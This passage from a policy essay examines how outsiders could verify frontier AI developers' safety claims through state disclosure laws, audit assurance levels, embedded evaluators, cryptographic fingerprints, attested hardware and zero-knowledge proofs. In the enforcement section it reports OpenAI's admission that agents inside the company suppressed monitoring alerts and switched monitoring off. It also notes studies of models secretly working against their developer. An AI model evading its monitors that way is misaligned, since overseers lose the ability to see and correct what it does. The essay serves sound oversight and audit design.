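A regulator's silence is much harder for an outsider to interpret. In the earlier invented example, a developer that withheld details had a 27% chance of having inadequate safeguards. Suppose a regulator reads everything and never publicly criticises adequate safeguards. If it publicly objects to half of the inadequate ones, its silence lowers the chance to about 16%. If it objects to only one in ten, its silence lowers the chance to about 25%. If it never publishes findings, the chance stays at 27%.

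State laws require California to publish an annual report on serious safety incidents from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. The reports will combine the information and remove the names, and they must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but a reader of a safety card will not be able to tell whether any of the incidents involved the model the card describes.

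Employees who have seen the full evidence could also prompt an investigation of a misleading card. California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing staff responsible for handling these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. New York's final act has no such protection, according to MultiState.

### False statements and enforcement

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. When Anthropic rated the risk in its February report, it apparently did not know about the gap in its biological classifiers, which looks like good faith. A court could still decide either way on whether it was reasonable to make the claim without checking every route to the models.

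Only each state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller company that lies about a powerful model breaks the law in all three states but faces no fine under these provisions. The fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity or a lost contract could easily cost more.

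Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the new California law, SB 53, with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, and does not list SB 53 among the grounds. Bonta may have chosen the older laws partly for their remedies. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

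The case also shows that an official with legal powers can struggle to get the facts. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Two months later, his office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem because the company had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

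According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A prosecutor should be free to use such evidence, but other developers will notice that a frank report can be cited in a lawsuit, when a vaguer one would often have satisfied the laws that require them to publish.

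## What independent verification would require

State laws let developers summarise and redact their safety evidence. Until Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, no state law requires an outsider to read the full text and tell the public what it shows. Financial auditors have long done this for company accounts. Investors don't see a company's invoices or customer contracts, but an auditor checks a sample of them and signs a public opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

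*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the companies that build the most capable AI models. An auditor would get deep access to confidential material, verify the company's safety claims, compare its practices with relevant standards and publish a conclusion. Several of the paper's 48 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might well carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal. However, the paper openly acknowledges how little the cheaper audits can prove.

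The proposal covers the whole company because a test of one part can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error.

An auditor can check the developer's own work or run independent tests, and a thorough audit needs both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow from the results. Independent tests use different methods, so they can find problems the developer never looked for.

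### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, its behaviour with classifiers on and off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model |
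| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Unredacted safety cases, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, training data, internal messages about safety, and major decisions as staff make them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
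| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and physical tests of sample chips | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

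An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so an audit can reach a high level and still conclude that the safeguards are terrible. The two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. Nobody seems to have hidden the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, so finding it would not have required an audit that can detect fraud. An AAL-1 audit of the public product would probably have missed the gap, but an AAL-2 audit could have found it if the auditor's sample had included the human-feedback platforms.

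METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it covered only the speed of the company's research, so it was not an AAL-2 audit. A level is informative only if the auditor also states what the audit covered. The scheme combines access, time, staffing and independence in one number, so two audits may fall short of AAL-2 for different reasons.

### Public and restricted versions in other fields

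Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the security functions the vendor claims it has. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, but the laboratory's detailed report stays confidential.

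Under the Common Criteria, a vendor whose security target contains trade secrets can publish a sanitised version that deletes or paraphrases them. The public version must still fairly represent the full one, and it cannot leave out what readers need to understand the product's security and the scope of the evaluation. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic redacted a route to a weapon, which would make this rule hard to meet. Under the Common Criteria approach, Anthropic could have paraphrased the route, and someone else would have checked the paraphrase.

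A certificate shows only that a product met the requirements its vendor chose. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a fairly high Common Criteria rating in 2002, but the requirements it met assumed a well-managed group of users who were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little evidence of how the system would cope with determined attackers on the internet. An AI developer could similarly pass an audit by making only claims that are easy to meet.

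In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks the security controls of a cloud provider or another company that handles customers' data, and sometimes its controls over related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results. Only a restricted group may use it, usually customers and business partners who sign a confidentiality agreement. The company can publish a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion and a short description of the system but leaves out the tests and results.

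Suppose a SOC 2 auditor checks 40 former employees and finds that two kept their access a week too long. The auditor may consider this too minor to change its favourable opinion. A customer with the SOC 2 report can see the two exceptions and ask about them, but someone with the SOC 3 report sees only the opinion.

Several of these practices would work for AI. An auditor can examine a period instead of a single day, which matters for a safeguard that might stop running unnoticed. A hospital or an insurer could get a more detailed report than the public. An independent body could check that the public version fairly represents the full one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor signs a statement that it is fair.

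Other parts are less suitable. An evaluator can test whether a firewall blocks a forbidden connection, but a classifier always has an error rate, and nobody has agreed what rate is acceptable. Common Criteria evaluations take months, during which an AI developer may change its classifiers several times. The SOC 3 format also leaves out too much. Two late account closures among 40 may be tolerable, but a single unprotected route to a model may be all a dangerous user needs. The public version of an AI audit should therefore give the number and severity of the exceptions, even if it withholds their details.

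### Conditions for a credible opinion

The auditor, rather than the company, has to choose what to examine. Suppose there are 20 routes to a company's models and one lacks a classifier. An auditor who checks five routes at random has a 25% chance of finding the gap. If the company picks the five, the chance may be close to zero even if everyone is honest, because staff are unlikely to suggest a route they have forgotten. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures of success and to widen the audit when they find something unexpected.

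A company will sometimes refuse an auditor's request for good reasons. If its reasons are inadequate, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards already allow. Milgrom's argument about silence suits this setting much better than it suits a safety card, because the auditor knows exactly what it asked for and can judge the company's reasons, whereas a public reader has to guess at both.

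The auditor also needs the right to publish an adverse opinion. Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that lists exceptions, an adverse one, or a disclaimer stating that they could not get enough evidence. The company should be able to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but it should not have a veto. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. They also expect companies to fix some problems before the report appears. Those fixes are good for safety but can make the company's record look cleaner than it was, so the report should say what the auditor first found.

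Auditors' pay and appointment are harder to arrange. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still hope that the company will hire it again. Financial regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are few frontier developers, and a specialist auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards arrangements in which the audited company does not pay the auditor directly. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

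A competent audit requires enough time as well as expertise. An AI audit may need experts in biology, security, how organisations work and model testing, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

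Companies already know several ways to let auditors examine secrets while protecting them. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" may examine the other company's confidential data but takes no part in decisions where that data would give an advantage. AI auditors could work on monitored computers at the developer's offices, with different specialists seeing different parts of the material. The developer should also promise not to read the auditor's private test questions or train on them, since either would spoil the next test.

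The public should learn when an audit ends early. When a listed US company changes its auditor, it must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose certain disagreements. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. No comparable rule applied to METR's pilot, in which companies could leave without an announcement. An AI auditor could publish a notice when its work starts and another when it ends. The second notice could give a general reason, such as a dispute over access.

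Finally, an opinion has to lapse when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and other matters after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Automatic monitoring would cover anything that changes daily. The opinion would list the conditions it depends on and expire when one fails. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change in a model should trigger a new review, so for now each opinion would need its own list of conditions.

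### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, which will let them watch models in training, follow decisions, talk to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

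OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, on terms that differ a good deal, as Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal calculations.

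The table compares both schemes with most of the conditions but leaves out the protection of secrets, which the companies have good reason to insist on anyway.

| Condition | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor chooses what to examine | Promised access is broad, but no standard defines it | Partly. METR sets its own priorities within one training run, while OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview |
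| Right to publish bad news | Evaluators can report incidents, but reporting standards do not exist yet | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, subject to redaction. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Independent pay and appointment | No. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly | Mixed. OpenAI chose all four, but METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Competence | Faculty specialises in AI, and Accenture knows how businesses use it | Strong, with each group working in its own field |
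| Notice of withdrawal | No public commitment apparent | No public commitment apparent |
| Renewal | Expected investment over five years | Short pilots, with a second Transluce study planned for early 2027 |

Anthropic's scheme is strongest on access and weakest on independence. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture does not seem to meet this condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

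Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, saying that it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent and that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Anthropic also discussed a pilot with METR, which would use its own money, and Abdullahi has since reported that METR received employee-level access. METR's use of its own money helps with the problem of pay, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

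According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that work on METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research began well before the pledge and was separate from it.

OpenAI has published more specific terms, which also make the limits clearer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors will receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, notes that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

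Zvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they give assessors nothing like an employee's access. Assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, for example, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and the published terms support their main point.

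Apollo's publication terms are better than those of METR's pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing text affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which would at least tell readers that a gap exists and who caused it.

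Goodfire's project is closer to consulting than to auditing, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The project may well make the models safer, but Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between consulting and auditing. Otherwise, a firm could end up auditing a system it helped fix, and so judging its own work.

### Tying an opinion to the deployed system

Even an excellent auditor can only give an opinion on the system it examined, while customers rely on the deployed configuration. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These details let readers notice differences the developer admits to between the tested and deployed systems, but they can't prove that the developer runs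 what the auditor tested.

One simple check, which Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-2, is to send the same prompts to both systems and compare the pattern of answers. This can reveal that a developer has substituted another model, but it may miss a small change to a classifier, which could leave the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. Cryptography and specialised hardware can provide stronger evidence that the two systems match.

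### Published fingerprints of withheld files

A developer can let an auditor check that a withheld file hasn't changed by publishing a fingerprint of it, which cryptographers call a commitment. To make the fingerprint, the developer adds a long random number to the file and runs both through a public formula called a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The developer later gives the file and the random number to the auditor, who repeats the calculation. If even one character of the file has changed, the result won't match the published fingerprint. A tester can do the same for an unpublished report.

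The random number protects short or predictable files. Without it, if a file contained only "yes" or "no", anyone could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. A long random number makes it infeasible to guess the contents this way.

This method takes little computation and works on files of any size. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second can fingerprint a one-terabyte model file in about 17 minutes. A developer could publish fingerprints of its unredacted risk report, the classifier's weights and the settings that decide where the classifier runs. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the same technique for training data, with a fingerprint recorded at each stage so that an auditor can detect tampering.

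A matching fingerprint proves that the auditor and the developer have the same file. It does not show that the file's contents are true, that the developer has no second version, or that the developer's servers use the file. Anthropic could have published a fingerprint of its biological classifier in May 2025, and the fingerprint would have matched throughout the eleven-month gap.

### Tests inside attested hardware

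Some modern chips can run a program in a sealed environment whose memory even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The chip can also sign a record of exactly which software it loaded. Engineers call this attestation, although here a machine signs the statement instead of a human reviewer. An audit could use it in four steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the testing software and publish its fingerprint.
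2. The chip loads the software, calculates the fingerprint itself and signs it with a key from the manufacturer.
3. Each side checks the signature. The developer then unlocks the encrypted model, and the auditor unlocks the encrypted test questions.
4. The software runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score, along with the model's fingerprint.

In a sealed computing environment, an auditor can test a model without getting a copy of it or showing the developer the questions. This would be especially useful for hazardous biology tests, where both sides have something dangerous or valuable to protect. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a test on Nvidia's H100 chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. As of January 2026, these trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. A frontier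 model runs across many chips, so the sealed environment would have to include all of them and the connections between them.

The result shows how one model performed on one test. To show that customers get the same model, the servers that handle their requests would also have to produce signed records, and someone would have to check that no other servers handle requests. The method also relies on the chip's manufacturer and on the physical security of the machine. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this kind of protection on several widely used processors. This is a problem for audits because the developer often controls the servers' building. Inspections would reduce the risk, which is one reason AAL-4 includes them.

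### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. The auditor then sends a question, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof. Anyone can check that the answer came from the fingerprinted weights without seeing them or having to trust a chip manufacturer.

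The main obstacle is computing time. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that could prove in under 15 minutes that one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model was computed correctly. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 300 test questions would take 75 hours on one such machine, which is acceptable for an audit, but a million customer requests would take more than 28 years. Newer systems may be faster, but leading models are much larger than the one tested.

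A classifier may be a better candidate for this kind of proof than a chatbot, because it can be much smaller and has to produce only a score or a verdict. A developer might prove a random sample of the classifier's decisions every day, provided the auditor chose the sample after the decisions were final.

A proof of this kind covers only the calculation. It can confirm a perfect score on the auditor's 300 questions even if they are all easy, so someone with expertise has to judge the questions. It also cannot reveal requests that never reached the classifier, because there was no calculation to prove. Someone with access to the company's records has to look for those.

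### A worked specification for one claim

A developer's claim that "the biological classifier covers all external traffic" would be too vague to audit. "External" could exclude contractors, who had access to Anthropic's models without the classifiers. "Covers" could mean that the classifier only records dangerous requests, or that it can also block them. "All" would be false for a developer like Anthropic, which lets some vetted customers use its models without classifiers. The invented specification below settles these points and assumes roughly the access of an AAL-2 audit.

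| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Public statement | "From January 1 to June 30, 2027, our biological classifier checked every request to our models from anyone who is not our employee, and could block the answer. This includes contractors and users of partner companies' services. The only exceptions are customers we have vetted for biological research, who made 0.1% of requests." |
| Confidential evidence | A list of every route to the models, daily counts of requests and classifier decisions for each route, the settings that can turn the classifier off, a record of who changed them, the list of exempt customers, and the classifier's weights, with a published fingerprint |
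| Auditor's test | Build a separate list of routes, compare the counts for every route and day, send test messages at unannounced times, and interview staff who can change the settings |
| Published opinion | "We agree with the statement, with one exception. On one of 14 routes, the classifier was off for three hours, and 41,000 requests went unchecked. The developer has fixed the cause, and we have confirmed the repair. We chose what to examine, and the developer refused no request. We did not assess how often the classifier misses dangerous content." |
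| Expiry | December 31, 2027, or earlier if the developer adds a route, replaces the classifier, widens the exemptions or finds another interruption |

The separate list of routes is the most important part of the test. The staff who wrote Anthropic's February report might have left the human-feedback platforms off their list, as the report did. An auditor could build its own list from payment records, login credentials and the logs of the computers that run the models. The platforms' users needed some way to log in, so the platforms should appear in at least one of these sources.

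The auditor has to compare the number of requests with the number of classifier decisions on each route, because a large total can hide a large gap. If a developer's models answered 40 billion requests in eleven months, 133 million unchecked exchanges would be only 0.3% of them, which could pass for an ordinary logging error. On the affected route, the comparison would show millions of requests and no classifier decisions. It would work even if the classifier's logging were switched off, because the computers running the models count requests separately. The auditor can do this step without reading anyone's conversations.

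The test messages check that the classifier can block an answer. They can be harmless, as long as they contain a marker that the classifier is set to treat as dangerous. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file in the same way. If the auditor sends one message a day through each of the 14 routes, it will send 2,534 over the 181 days. A blocked message shows that the safeguard was on at that moment, but not that it would detect a real request for help with a weapon. That needs a separate test by people who know the biology.

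Very little in the public columns of this specification would help an attacker. The opinion gives the length and size of the interruption but not the route or setting that caused it, and is published only after the repair. The auditor should publish it on its own website so that the developer cannot quietly remove it. The developer would have two business days to report any of the listed changes, and the auditor would then mark the opinion as suspended. If the developer opened a new route through a partner company in September, customers would see that the opinion was suspended until the auditor had checked that route.
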